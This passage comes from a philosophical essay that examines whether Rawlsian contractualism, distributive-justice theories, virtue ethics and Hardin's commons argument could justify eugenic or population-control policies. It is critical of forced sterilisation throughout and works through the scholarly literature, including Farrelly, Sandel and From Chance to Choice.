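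Rawls thought that nobody deserves their talents, any more than they deserve to be born rich. He proposed treating the distribution of talents as "in some respects a common asset", by which he meant that gifted people should profit from their gifts only on terms that also help the less fortunate. The phrase sounds a little like Galton's wish to classify people by civic usefulness, but Rawls said that gifted people keep a right to their natural assets, under the liberty that protects the integrity of the person. So a government that may tax a pianist's earnings still may not force her to have children in order to pass on her talent.

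### What Rawls wrote about eugenics

The passage comes at the end of section 17. Rawls has been treating natural talents as a fact of nature, and he now admits that society affects them. A caste system, for example, tends to divide people into separate biological populations. He mentions that eugenic policies are possible and writes, "I shall not consider questions of eugenics", but he goes on to make several claims about them. His argument can be set out in five steps:

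1. Greater natural assets help anyone to pursue the life they prefer.
2. The parties care about their descendants.
3. They therefore want their descendants to have the best genetic endowment, "assuming their own to be fixed".
4. Each generation owes later ones reasonable policies for this purpose.
5. Over time, a society should therefore at least preserve the general level of natural abilities and "prevent the diffusion of serious defects".

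Rawls adds that the parties would have to be willing to accept the principles behind these measures for the sake of their successors. He also says that the less fortunate do not generally gain from policies that reduce other people's talents. He calls the matter "speculative and difficult" and ends by conjecturing that a society might eventually combine the greatest equal liberty with the greatest equal talent.

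The passage doesn't mention force, and a government could take "steps" by offering free genetic tests. Even so, parts of the argument are doubtful. The first step is plausible for health but less so for abilities that are valuable mainly because other people lack them. The last step assumes that serious defects would spread if society did nothing, but for rare recessive conditions this happens extremely slowly. For example, a special diet now allows people with phenylketonuria to have children. Suppose they have as many as anyone else, and that new mutations used to replace exactly the faulty gene copies lost when patients had no children. Starting from 1 birth in 50,000, the number of affected births would take about 93 generations, or more than two thousand years, to double, and doctors may have a better treatment by then.

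### Would the parties risk being sterilised?

Not knowing their own genes would not by itself lead people to reject sterilisation. Suppose a policy would sterilise 1 person in 1,000, lowering each one's well-being by 30 points, and raise everyone else's by 0.05 points through lower taxes. A person with an equal chance of being anyone would gain about 0.02 points on average, and would accept the policy if they simply maximised expected well-being. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend average utilitarianism.

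Rawls thought that the parties would refuse such gambles because they have no good basis for estimating the odds, they are choosing for their whole lives, and some possible results are intolerable. Critics reply that this is too cautious, since sensible people risk death on the road to visit a friend. That is a fair objection to the difference principle, which gives the worst-off priority even when everyone else would gain far more, but it is less persuasive about basic liberties. A sterilised woman did not choose her risk as a driver does; other people decided that the loss of her fertility was worth a small tax cut. Rawls wrote in a later preface that the case for the basic liberties is much stronger than the case for the difference principle.

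If the parties do give liberty priority, no gain in the next generation's talents could justify forced surgery or forced contraceptive implants. Rawls allowed limits on liberty for the sake of liberty, but sterilisation gives nobody more liberty. Even if severe disabilities prevent people from using their liberty, as a eugenicist might argue, sterilisation only prevents the birth of someone who would have had less. People can rationally agree to coercion when each of them gains from the restraint of the others, as the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued about limits on births, but the person whom the state sterilises usually does not gain.

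The priority of liberty allows a few compulsory measures, such as taxes to fund free clinics. The parties might also accept the law requiring couples who already use IVF to test for Tay-Sachs disease, because they would lose little if they turned out to be in such a couple.

### Do the parties know that they will exist?

Rawls's parties represent members of an ongoing society, so they can assume that they will exist. Suppose that 20 million different people might be born. One policy would create 10 million of them with a well-being of 80, and another would create 12 million with a well-being of 70. Parties who know that they will exist prefer the first policy. If they instead had an equal chance of being any of the 20 million, and counted never existing as 0, their expected well-being would be 40 under the first policy and 42 under the second, so they would prefer the second. A contract among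 possible people would therefore favour larger populations, and would oppose sterilisation mainly because it reduces everyone's chance of being born.

It is hard to see why possible people should have a say in choosing fair terms. In *Neo-eugenics and disability rights in philosophical perspective*, Wikler and Palmer (1992) point out that a child nobody has conceived exists only as an idea, so a decision not to conceive "him" is not directed at any real individual.

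Parties who know that they exist have little reason to want sterilisation for their own sake. If one of them turns out to have an inherited disease, sterilising her parents would not have given her a healthier life. She can want treatment and support for herself, and she can want her descendants to be healthy, whoever they turn out to be. Rawls's argument relies on the second wish. That wish is reasonable, and it is why people ask for genetic tests, but it is not obviously strong enough to outweigh her own interest in being able to have descendants.

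### Two readings of Rawls

In *Distinguishing genetics and eugenics on the basis of fairness*, Ledley (1994) argues that the original position forbids most eugenics. He assumes that the parties do not know their genetic constitution and will not consent to social structures that might limit their own potential. He concludes that genetic interventions must extend people's liberties and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This rules out negative eugenics, which would further penalise people already at a genetic disadvantage. Positive eugenics is permissible only if it gives the least advantaged an absolute benefit, is acceptable to the people subject to it and supports equal basic liberties.

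Fox's *Luck, Genes, and Equality* (2007) interprets section 17 in almost the opposite way. Fox reads Rawls as arguing that distributive justice may morally require genetic intervention in the traits of offspring. He opens by quoting Rawls on what earlier generations "owe" to later ones, but the quotation omits the sentence in which Rawls sets eugenics aside.

Ledley and Fox disagree less than they seem to. Ledley thinks of the parties as people whom a policy might harm, while Fox thinks of them as ancestors who want to help their descendants. A safe gene therapy that parents welcome could satisfy both. They conflict when helping later generations requires a sacrifice from someone living now, and in those cases the priority of liberty supports Ledley. But his premise about consent is too strong, because the parties would surely accept some compulsory schooling and quarantine, which also constrain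 people. Ledley also warns that simple departures from Rawls's first principles could permit eugenics. The tax-cut example shows how easily this could happen, since it changes only one thing, which is to let the parties gamble.

### Equality, a minimum, or priority for the worst-off

Rawls applied his principles to social goods such as income and liberty. He left out health, vigour, intelligence and imagination, which he called natural primary goods. *New life sciences innovation and distributive justice* reports the political philosopher Colin Farrelly's explanation that institutions influenced these goods but did not directly control them. Farrelly thinks that as genetic technology gives institutions more control over them, a theory of justice has to cover them.

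*The Genetic Difference Principle* (Farrelly 2004) compares three ways to do this. Genetic equality would give everyone equal genetic potential, as far as other values allow. A genetic decent minimum would bring everyone up to a threshold and ignore inequalities above it. The genetic difference principle would arrange inequalities in the relevant genes so that they most benefit the least advantaged. Suppose three policies would give three groups of children the following prospects, and 40 is a decent minimum.

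| Policy | Best endowed | Middle | Worst endowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 45 |
| C | 80 | 65 | 55 |

Someone who cared only about equality would choose A. Someone who cared only about meeting the minimum would have no reason to prefer one policy over another, because all three meet it. Someone who followed the genetic difference principle would choose C.

Farrelly thinks all three principles face problems when money is short. A government might have to choose between good schools for everyone and a treatment that slightly raised the intelligence of the least gifted. The strict difference principle would favour the treatment even if poor children with ordinary genes lost far more from bad schools. He also thinks none of the principles protects freedom. He points out that a society could already pursue a genetic minimum by regulating who may have children with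 whom, and he asks why a state that followed the strict difference principle would not sterilise people who would fail to "maximise the genetic endowments of the next generation".

That worry depends on what counts as benefiting the least advantaged. Preventing the births of particular people does not benefit them. Sterilisation has support only if "the least advantaged" means whoever is at the bottom of the next generation, because the state can then improve that position by changing who occupies it. But this reading leaves out the reason for caring about the worst-off, which is that they are people who could be doing better. Rawls would also have rejected the policy before reaching this question, because he gives the basic liberties priority over the difference principle.

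Farrelly's solution is to require only the greatest *reasonable* benefit to the least advantaged. He would let the state limit reproductive freedom if its aim were pressing and substantial, the means were rationally connected to that aim, the measure impaired freedom as little as possible, and its effects were proportionate to the aim's importance. This closely resembles the test Canadian courts use for limits on constitutional rights. Virginia's sterilisation law would fail the test because the state never showed that the operations would work, but a law on testing IVF embryos for Tay-Sachs might pass.

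The test is sensible, but it protects liberty less securely than Rawls's theory does, because Farrelly weighs liberty against other demands of justice instead of ranking it first. Liberty's protection therefore depends on judges who ask for evidence, which the Supreme Court did not do in *Buck v. Bell*.

### *From Chance to Choice* and its critic

*From Chance to Choice* (Buchanan, Brock, Daniels and Wikler, 2000), the most influential book on genetics and justice, starts from equal opportunity. This can mean removing only legal barriers, removing informal discrimination as well, or also making up for the bad luck of being born into a poor family. A further step would be to make up for bad luck in genes. The book takes this step only part of the way, arguing that justice requires genetic intervention to prevent or reduce serious limitations caused by disease.

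They reject full genetic equality because people disagree about which traits are valuable, and because the traits that bring success change with the economy. If a government equalised children's talents for farm work, those children might grow up to need computer skills instead. Such economic change is also a good argument against a compulsory breeding programme, which takes even longer to produce results.

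They propose a sliding scale for the use of force. The case for intervening in a pregnancy gets stronger as the harm to be prevented becomes more serious and likely, and weaker as the risks increase or a more important part of the mother's freedom is at stake. Like Farrelly's test, this requires someone to judge how to weigh these factors.

Arneson, in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?* (2002), complains that the book as a whole sets out plausible principles, such as freedom, preventing harm and equal opportunity, but seldom settles which should take priority when they conflict. He also thinks it exaggerates how new the problem is. Schools and vaccinations already alter people's traits to improve their lives, and gene therapy would be one more tool. Even the question of what sort of people there should be is old, because everyone has long known that the choice of a spouse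 affects the children.

Arneson would go back to the more basic principle of improving people's lives while giving extra weight to those whose lives would otherwise go badly. He applies this to well-being, not just to income or other resources, and denies that disagreement about the good life makes it impossible to judge who is worse off.

One of the book's puzzles shows the appeal of this approach. In Buchanan's analogy, as Cavaliere describes it, a group meets to play cards. Half want to play bridge and would be bored by Go Fish, a simple children's game, but Go Fish is all the other half can manage. Economies involve the same conflict, because one that demands complex skills is more productive but leaves more people unable to take part. Suppose bridge would give the two halves a well-being of 100 and 16, and Go Fish 64 and 49. Bridge has the higher total, 116 against 113. One simple way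 to give priority to the worse-off is to add up the square roots instead, which makes Go Fish better by 15 to 14.

Arneson's principle makes such trade-offs explicit, although someone still has to choose the weights. A more serious problem for assessing eugenics is that, by Arneson's own account, it is well defined only when the number of people is fixed. He offers no version for other cases, so the principle can compare card games, schools and therapies, but not a world in which a woman has two children with one in which the state has sterilised her.

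### Treatment, compensation and prevention

Many egalitarians think it is unfair for people to be worse off through bad luck, and people's genes are as much a matter of luck as their parents' wealth. Rawls took a slightly different view, writing that the natural distribution of talents is "neither just nor unjust" and that justice concerns how institutions deal with it. On either view, society owes something to a child born with a serious genetic condition, but what it owes could take several forms.

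Treatment removes or reduces the condition, as the special diet does for phenylketonuria. Compensation doesn't change the condition but makes up for it with money, personal help or accessible buildings. Both help the person who had the bad luck. They involve some compulsion, since taxpayers have to pay for them and a court may order treatment for a child whose parents refuse it, but they don't require anyone to give up having children.

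Prevention doesn't make up for anyone's bad luck, because it ensures that a person with the condition is never born. A government can still favour it because it is cheaper or because parents want it. The complaint that genetic luck is unfair mainly supports health care and help for disabled people, though it may seem at first to support eugenics. It also supports offering tests, since otherwise only richer parents could afford them, but compelling people to use them would need a different argument.

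### Who paid and who gained

Daniel Wikler, who co-wrote *From Chance to Choice*, asked in a 1999 article what was inherently wrong with eugenics. He set aside racism, class bias and attacks on reproductive freedom, because someone can want to improve human heredity without any of them. He also rejected the idea that the wrong lay in involving the state, since the state runs vaccination campaigns too. He did not accept that eugenics was wrong because people could never agree on the ideal human being, since they can agree that Tay-Sachs disease is terrible without agreeing on an ideal. Wikler concluded that eugenics raises many of the same moral problems as public health, and that the critical ones concern the distribution of burdens and benefits.

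He and his co-authors developed this view in the book, in what they called an autopsy of eugenics. According to Cavaliere, they considered five accounts of what had gone wrong and denied that a social goal was suspect in itself. Their main complaint was that the "underclass", whose genes the eugenicists did not want, also bore the harm.

The burden of the historical programmes fell mostly on poor, disabled and institutionalised people, and in several countries mostly on women. The savings went to taxpayers, and the promised improvement in heredity, had it come, would have benefited later generations. Holmes compared Carrie Buck's sacrifice with a soldier's, but a country that conscripts soldiers usually honours them and pays pensions to the wounded. Survivors of sterilisation mostly faced shame, and any compensation came decades later.

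Unfair distribution, however, was only part of what was wrong. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the Supreme Court objected that the state sterilised thieves but not embezzlers, and Oklahoma could have met that objection by sterilising embezzlers too. Suppose that Virginia had looked for hereditary disease in rich and poor families alike, drawn 8,300 names by lot from those affected, and paid each person generously after the operation. This would have been fairer, but operating on people who refused would still have been an outrage. Wikler could reply that the remaining wrong is coercion, which is not part of eugenics as such. That is a reasonable answer to his question about eugenics in general, but an account of the actual programmes must include both the unfairness and the coercion.

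*Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* instead identifies two great evils of eugenic policies, involuntary interference with reproduction and the implication that less healthy lives have less value. A policy could be voluntary and spread its burdens evenly but still carry that implication. Wikler and Palmer acknowledge that when doctors help parents avoid a condition, people who have it may hear that others regret their existence, even if nobody intends that message. They answer that prospective parents are choosing between imagined children, who are only lists of attributes, and would love an actual child whatever its attributes.

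That is a good defence of parents, but it would not help a government much. A state that published a list of people who may not reproduce would be sending an explicit message to existing citizens who have the listed conditions.

### People the contract leaves out

Rawls's agreement may leave out the people most at risk from eugenic policy. His theory is about citizens who are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". The parties to the agreement represent people with two moral powers: a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities have neither. Philosophers such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum have objected that a theory of justice should not begin by leaving these people out. If the basic liberties belong only to those who can cooperate, the agreement does not forbid the state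 from sterilising people who cannot.

Rawls admitted that people who permanently lack the moral powers might be a difficulty for his theory, but he did not try to resolve it. His defenders say that he was simplifying, and that one can work out justice among cooperating citizens first and then extend it. Theorists often work this way, but it is risky here because the terms are settled before the excluded people are considered. Rawls also recognised natural duties that do not depend on any institution, such as the duty not to injure others, and these would rule out most forced operations. But he described them as holding among "equal moral persons", which again leaves unclear what is owed to people who lack the moral powers.

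A better repair is to thicken the veil of ignorance. The parties could be trustees who do not know whether the person they represent has the moral powers. Anyone can lose those powers through an accident or dementia, so even Rawls's original parties have some reason to insure against losing them. A trustee would not accept a rule that let officials operate on her client for other people's convenience. She might accept an operation that clearly served the client's own interests, but would want someone independent to confirm that it did. The drawback is that the contract then relies on a prior conviction that everyone's interests count, including those of people who will never contribute economically, instead of being an agreement among people who cooperate for mutual advantage.

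Even a state that denied rights only to people without the two moral powers would have to decide who lacked them. Virginia's officials would have denied Carrie Buck those rights, although she had both powers.

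## What do virtue theories say about selective breeding?

Virtue theory judges acts by what a person of good character would do. Plato, in the *Republic*, and his pupil Aristotle, in the *Politics*, both wanted the state to control who had children, and both would have refused to raise some newborns. Yet virtue theory seems to offer eugenicists little support, because few people admire an official who sterilises a frightened woman.

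### Plato's rigged lottery

Socrates, the main speaker in the *Republic*, notes that his friend Glaucon breeds hunting dogs and pedigree cocks from the best animals in their prime, because otherwise the stock would degenerate. Socrates proposes to do the same with the guardians, the class that defends and rules his ideal city. He says the best men should sleep with the best women as often as possible and the worst with the worst as seldom as possible, and the city should rear only the children of the best.

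The rulers bring this about by fraud. They hold festivals with hymns and sacrifices, where guardians pair off by lot, and they rig the draw so that an inferior man blames his luck rather than the rulers. Young men who fight well win more frequent sex, which gives the rulers a pretext for getting as many children from them as possible. The rulers also adjust the number of marriages to keep the population about the same despite war and disease.

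In Plato's city, women bear children for the city from twenty to forty, and men father them from about twenty-five to fifty-five. Officials take every baby. Nurses bring up the children of good parents in a separate quarter, where mothers come to breastfeed without learning which child is their own. The officials "properly dispose of in secret" the children of inferior parents and any born defective. Scholars disagree about whether Plato meant that the officials would leave these babies to die. Guardians past the age limits may choose their own partners, except close relatives, but the city will not rear any child they conceive.

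The scheme is also meant to unite the city. Socrates argues that if no guardian knows his own child, they will all rejoice and grieve at the same births and deaths, as a whole body feels the pain in one finger. Plato uses the comparison to describe sympathy, though the babies removed by his city's officials would receive none. Hoche later compared the state to a body to argue for discarding the parts he considered worthless.

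### Aristotle's marriage law

Aristotle rejected the plan to abolish families because he thought people neglect what they hold in common, but he still gave the lawgiver wide control over marriage. In Book VII of the *Politics*, he recommends that women marry at about eighteen and men at about thirty-seven, so that both lose their fertility at around the same time. He believed very young parents had small, weak children, and he noted young mothers were more likely to die in childbirth. He also thought parents should have a physique somewhere between an athlete's and an invalid's, and that the law should make pregnant women walk every day to a temple of the gods of childbirth for exercise.

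Aristotle's other rules are much harsher. He wanted a law against rearing any deformed child and a limit on the number of children, with abortion for couples who exceeded it, before the foetus had life and sensation.

| | Plato | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Guardians | Citizens, but not slaves or foreign labourers |
| Choice of partner | Rulers decide, through rigged lots | Couples marry, under rules about age and physique |
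| Limits on numbers | Rulers set the number of marriages | Law sets the number of children |
| Newborns the city will not rear | Those with inferior parents, and any born defective | Those born deformed |
| Family life | Abolished for guardians | Kept |

### Whose bodies are they?

Aristotle based his case on the view that a city exists so that its citizens can be happy, and that happiness consists in exercising virtue. He thought that nature, habit and reason make people good, and that the lawgiver has to begin with the body because it develops before the soul.

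A modern government could accept all of that and conclude only that it should pay for midwives and schools. To justify compulsion, Aristotle needs a further premise, which he states in Book VIII, that citizens do not belong to themselves but "all belong to the state". Ojakangas (2017), in *Biopolitics in the Political Thought of Classical Greece*, finds no hint in the *Politics* that Aristotle thought state control of private life needed defending. He thinks Greeks generally saw their cities this way.

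Unlike Pearson, who valued the nation apart from its members, Aristotle wrote that a city is happy only if all its citizens are. But he excluded craftsmen and farm workers from citizenship, because he thought virtue required leisure, and he wanted slaves to work the land. A deformed baby never became a citizen, so its happiness did not count toward the city's.

Aristotle's own theory of virtue gives breeding a fairly small role. He says that habit can turn some inborn qualities to good or bad, and he relies mostly on education to make people virtuous. He also says that a good man can make the best of poverty and disease, though he doubts that such a man can be fully happy. On this account, a child with a twisted leg might grow up brave and just, but Aristotle's proposed law against raising deformed children would deny the child that chance.

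### What modern virtue theorists keep

Philosophers revived virtue ethics in the second half of the twentieth century. Rosalind Hursthouse, one of its leading defenders, holds that an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances, and that virtues are the traits people need in order to flourish. Modern virtue theorists keep Aristotle's interest in character and practical judgement but drop his defence of slavery and his view that citizens belong to the state. Alasdair MacIntyre also rejected Aristotle's admiration for self-sufficiency. He argued that everyone depends on others in infancy, illness and old age, so a good life requires virtues of giving and receiving care.

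A virtue theorist can judge a policy by the character it expresses and the character it forms. A compassionate official pays attention to the person in front of him, whereas Priddy saw young women who could have been useful servants if they had stopped getting pregnant. A just official gives people what he owes them, whether or not they are useful. Humility matters because people know little about one another's lives, as the emergency staff showed when they badly misjudged life with a spinal injury. Arrogance here means claiming the authority to settle what another person is worth, as officials did when they sorted citizens into "fit" and "unfit". People who only want to prevent Tay-Sachs don't claim that authority.

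Policies also shape the character of the people who carry them out or live under them. A doctor whose government allows him to deceive resistant patients, as Japan's did, gets practice in lying to people who trust him. Parents may learn to hide a child's seizures from a doctor who might report them. A citizen who keeps seeing posters about the cost of hereditary illness may start to see his neighbour as an expense. These psychological claims are plausible, but philosophers have mostly asserted them without testing them.

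Sparrow suggests that virtue ethics may work better than theories based on rights when a choice changes who will be born. A defender of rights has to find someone whom the choice wrongs, while a virtue theorist can say that a woman was callous to conceive Anna instead of waiting for Ben, even if she made nobody worse off.

The virtue-based objection to coercive eugenics has a weakness, because kind people can do terrible things. Suppose that a Swedish doctor sincerely pitied a woman with an intellectual disability and sterilised her against her will to spare her the strain of motherhood. He wronged her as much as a cruel doctor would have. To explain why, a virtue theorist has to say that he lacked justice, and that justice includes respecting her claim to her own body. That explanation seems right, but it relies on the same claim that defenders of rights make.

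Rights in turn depend on the character of the people who administer them, as Carrie Buck's lawyer and guardian showed.

### Sandel on mastery and gifts

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) writes that "removing the coercion does not vindicate eugenics". Defenders of liberal eugenics, by contrast, usually say that the old programmes were wrong because they used force. Sandel compares two American sperm banks. Robert Graham founded the Repository for Germinal Choice to improve humanity's "germ plasm", and hoped to use sperm from Nobel laureates. California Cryobank is an ordinary business whose co-founder despises Graham's eugenics. But it accepts fewer than 5 per cent of the men who apply, and its ideal donor is a six-foot graduate with blond hair, brown eyes and dimples, because that is what its customers want. Sandel thinks that anyone who objects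 to the first bank's eugenics should object to the second bank too, since both make children into products of deliberate design.

Sandel objects to the desire for mastery in parents who design their children. Unlike Habermas, he does not think the main problem is that design takes away the child's freedom, since nobody chooses their own genes. People choose their friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but they have to love whatever child arrives. Sandel says this teaches parents an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William F. May. Parents who design a child lose some of that openness, even if they never bully the child.

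He expects the damage to spread beyond the family. People will become less humble about their talents, and they will be held responsible for more. Once parents can choose a child's traits, others can blame them for choosing badly or not choosing. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place may one day blame him for being too short.

Sandel argues that solidarity will suffer too, and compares it to insurance. Suppose ten people in a hundred will develop an illness that costs $50,000 to treat. If nobody knows which ten, all hundred can insure themselves for $5,000 each. If a test identifies the ten, the other ninety have no selfish reason to pay. Similarly, Sandel thinks successful people share their wealth because they realise their talents were luck. If talent came from design, they would feel they owed nobody anything.

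This last prediction is doubtful. A woman whose parents chose her genes for mathematics did nothing to earn them, so she has as much reason as anyone to think herself lucky. Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, adds that chance would still affect people's lives even if parents controlled every gene, since two people with equally good genes can fare very differently. The legal record does not obviously support Sandel's fear either. Many countries strengthened their laws protecting disabled people in the same decades that prenatal testing became routine, although voluntary selection has not reached the scale Sandel imagines.

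Kurtulmuş reports a more general objection from the philosopher Frances Kamm. People who want mastery as a means to something good, such as a child's health, still value things beyond their own will. Even someone who wants mastery for its own sake may act permissibly. Kamm imagines a scientist who works on a cure for congenital blindness only because he wants power over nature, and holds that nobody should stop him, even if he may not be admirable.

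Sandel answered that he was worried about enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being" and was not condemning individual motives. He argued that people who alter themselves to suit the world give up the harder task of changing the world. This complaint applies well to state eugenics. A government that responds to poverty by preventing poor people from having children is changing its population to suit its institutions, when it could have changed wages or schools.

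But Sandel's argument does not explain why sterilising Carrie Buck was so much worse than choosing a tall sperm donor. Both may show a desire for mastery, but only Buck was forced to have surgery. Sandel never says that coercion is harmless, and he can condemn it on other grounds.

### What would a good parent do?

McDougall (2007), in *Parental virtue*, applies virtue ethics to having children. She argues that a reproductive choice is right if a virtuous parent would make it, and that parental virtues are the traits that help children flourish, given what children are like. Children's characteristics are partly unpredictable, so parents need "acceptingness". Parents also need commitment, because children depend on adults for years, and concern for their children's future independence, because children grow up to make their own decisions. In an earlier article, McDougall used acceptingness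 to argue against choosing a child's sex.

In *Is "Acceptingness" A Parental Virtue?*, Farrelly (2008) doubts that acceptingness is a parental virtue. He points out that children are not born with a fixed set of characteristics for their parents to accept. A three-year-old cannot read, and a good parent tries to change that. If parents may use food and schooling to make a child less likely to be stunted or illiterate, he sees no reason to rule out a genetic treatment for cystic fibrosis, as long as it works and is not too risky or intrusive. He agrees that controlling parents are bad parents, but he thinks there are simpler explanations for this than a lack of acceptingness. Parents who try to engineer the next Picasso, for example, misunderstand genetics and leave the child too little room to choose her own life.

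In a second essay, *Virtue Ethics and Prenatal Genetic Enhancement*, Farrelly (2008) goes further and argues that virtue may sometimes *require* parents to use a safe and effective enhancement before birth. But he also describes what such an enhancement could not replace. When a father reads Winnie-the-Pooh to his daughter, he develops her mind, but he also gives them something to talk about and reminds himself how a child thinks. A gene for better memory would only develop her mind. This seems a better account than Sandel's of what parents could lose by relying on genetics, because it does not depend on treating natural genes as special.

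Neither writer's argument transfers easily from parents to governments. Farrelly says that parents should take an active part in shaping their children because the children are *theirs*. An official who decides which strangers may reproduce has no such relationship with the resulting children and will not help raise them.

Farrelly discusses governments in a later book, *Genetic Ethics*. According to its review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he thinks eugenic aims can be defensible and "even morally obligatory" if the science is sound and the aims are justified. His ideal policymaker is just, benevolent, and humble enough to recognise how much she does not know. She might help parents select embryos without a disability while also supporting policies that show respect for disabled people. She would have little reason to use compulsory sterilisation, because she could not undo it if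 she turned out to be wrong.

### Would accepting what is given forbid medicine?

If people ought to accept what nature gives them, it seems they ought to accept smallpox. Some people have believed something close to this. In *Our Bodies, Our Choices*, a review of the book Sandel based on his essay, Konner (2007) writes that medieval clerics warned that medical treatment showed a lack of faith.

Sandel replies that healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish rather than overriding them. This answer is reasonable for a broken arm but less helpful in one of his own examples, in which two boys are equally short, one because he lacks growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. The same injections would help both boys, and both would face the same teasing without them, but only one has a disease.

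The answer also does not cover embryo selection. Testing embryos for Tay-Sachs heals nobody, since it leads to the birth of a different child. Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), another review of the book, notes that Sandel accepts some very similar technologies when they address real health conditions, which could make a ban on enhancement hard to enforce. If he accepts embryo selection on medical grounds, he needs a reason other than healing.

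Appealing to disease is risky because the Nazis also did so to justify their sterilisation law. Sandel quotes James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, as saying of people who are "really stupid" that he "would call that a disease". If curing diseases is always allowed, a government can justify almost anything by widening the definition of disease.

A better reply is that acceptance is one virtue among several. May distinguished accepting love, which affirms a child as she is, from transforming love, which seeks her good, and he thought that each goes wrong without the other. Parents who refuse a child medicine show too little transforming love, and those who drill a miserable child for tennis championships show too little accepting love. The bioethicist Bonnie Steinbock, quoted in a textbook edition of *The Case against Perfection*, concluded that critics of enhancement really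 object to a style of parenting and not to a technology. This reply allows for medical treatment, but it leaves parents and governments to judge how to balance the two kinds of love.

### Does the theory give definite answers?

Sparrow thinks it is difficult to give an uncontroversial account of the virtues that has enough content to settle questions about enhancement. He adds that people with altered natures might have different virtues, and that it is not clear why anyone should prefer ours.

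Virtue theorists have reached different conclusions. Farrelly thinks that good parents might be obliged to enhance a child before birth, whereas Tonkens, in *Parental virtue and prenatal genetic alteration research*, argues that good parents have compelling reason not to consent to it. McDougall has also drawn different conclusions from her own theory. In 2007 she found that it did not clearly settle whether parents may select a child with an impairment. In another essay, she argued that parents who have an impairment may be justified in choosing a child who shares it, because what a child needs to flourish depends partly on the child's surroundings.

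Some of this disagreement is about facts. Farrelly discusses safe and effective techniques, while Tonkens discusses the techniques available now, so both could be right. McDougall's case is harder to resolve this way, because people who agree on every fact about a deaf child's life may still disagree about whether she is flourishing.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that virtue ethics may be of little help when good individual choices have bad collective results, such as the loss of cognitive diversity that worries Gyngell and Douglas. If every loving couple chose an extroverted child because extroverts are happier on average, none of them would be unkind or foolish, so examining their characters would not reveal the problem. A wise policymaker would notice it by working out the consequences, much as a utilitarian would.

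Like other moral theories, virtue theories leave a great deal open. Utilitarians disagree about how to value populations, and Rawls's readers disagree about whether he required genetic intervention or ruled most of it out. Virtue theorists agree more about vices than about virtues. They argue over whether acceptingness is a virtue, but none recommends cruelty, contempt or deceit, so their verdict on doctors who tricked patients into being sterilised is much firmer than their verdict on choosing embryos. They would probably accept a law requiring couples who already use IVF to test for Tay-Sachs, since legislators could support it out of compassion for a child who would otherwise die slowly, without ranking anyone's worth.

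### Real and counterfeit virtue

The eugenicists claimed to be prudent about the future and to be doing their civic duty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes many of the scientists and policymakers who took up Galton's ideas as "seemingly well-intended". A critic might reply that they had only what Aristotle calls cleverness, which is skill in reaching any goal, and lacked practical wisdom, which requires a good goal. But a eugenicist would deny that the goal was bad, so the critic is assuming what has to be proved.

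The critic can avoid this by using standards that eugenicists would accept in any other field. Prudent people, whatever their aims, check the facts carefully before doing something they cannot undo. An engineer who approved a bridge after a glance would be imprudent, even if the bridge was a good idea. The coin test on Carrie Buck's baby was no more careful than that glance, and German judges who almost never refused an application probably did not look hard for mistakes.

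People who do their civic duty generally know what they are doing, so the women whom Priddy's staff did not tell about their operations had something taken from them rather than sacrificing it for their country. People also show civic duty mainly by what they give up themselves. Holmes did this as a young man, when he was wounded three times fighting in the American Civil War. When he praised sacrifice again in *Buck v. Bell*, the sacrifice was Carrie Buck's rather than his own.

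None of these tests depends on sterilisation being wrong, so a supporter of a eugenic law could use them to condemn how officials carried it out. They also do not show that every eugenicist was dishonest. The Eugenics Society eventually dropped Fisher's misleading figure of 17 per cent, and Fisher had eight children, in keeping with his belief that able people should have large families.

A eugenicist who was careful, honest and willing to bear the same burdens would pass all these tests. To condemn her, a virtue theorist would have to argue that a compassionate and just person would not force the operation on a woman who refused it, however good the evidence was. The eugenicist could still dispute this moral claim about what people owe one another.

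## Can overpopulation justify forced limits on births?

A government that limits every couple to one child because water or farmland is running out doesn't have to judge whose children would be better or show that any trait is inherited. It does have to show that a smaller population would be better and that limiting births would achieve it. That effect is much easier to establish than it is for most inherited traits, because preventing births reduces numbers at once. It is just as hard to show that coercion is necessary and morally permissible.

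In practice, population control and eugenics have often merged. Santana Sánchez (2026), in *What Happens When Transitional Justice Leaves Victims of Reproductive Violence Behind?*, notes that forced sterilisation has served population control, eugenics and genocide. Officials who want fewer births usually start with people who find it hard to refuse, so the policy ends up targeting the poor. Some people promoted both causes. Frederick Osborn led the American Eugenics Society and later the Population Council, which funded birth control programmes around the world, and he wrote in 1968 that eugenic goals were most likely to be reached under another name. In 1988, China's Gansu province added a eugenic rule to the national limit on births by requiring people with certain intellectual disabilities to be sterilised before they could marry.

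### The herdsmen and the pasture

The best-known modern argument for compulsion comes from the American ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Hardin took his main example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, in which herdsmen share an open pasture. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra cow is worth 100 to its owner. The cow eats grass that the other cattle need, so each of the ten herdsmen loses 15. The owner still gains 85 overall, so he adds the cow. If all ten do the same, each gains 100 from his own cow but loses 150 from the ten extra cows, which leaves him 50 worse off.

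Hardin's argument about births can be set out in five steps:

1. A finite world can support only a finite number of people.
2. People who share a resource overuse it, because each keeps the gain and spreads the cost.
3. In a welfare state, parents have the child they want while everyone shares the cost of supporting it.
4. Appeals to conscience fail, because people who ignore them have more children than people who listen.
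5. Society must therefore restrict births by "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected".

Hardin's examples of coercion include taxes and parking meters, so he did not necessarily mean surgery. He also points out that nobody tries to stop bank robbers by appealing to their sense of responsibility, and nobody regrets limiting their freedom.

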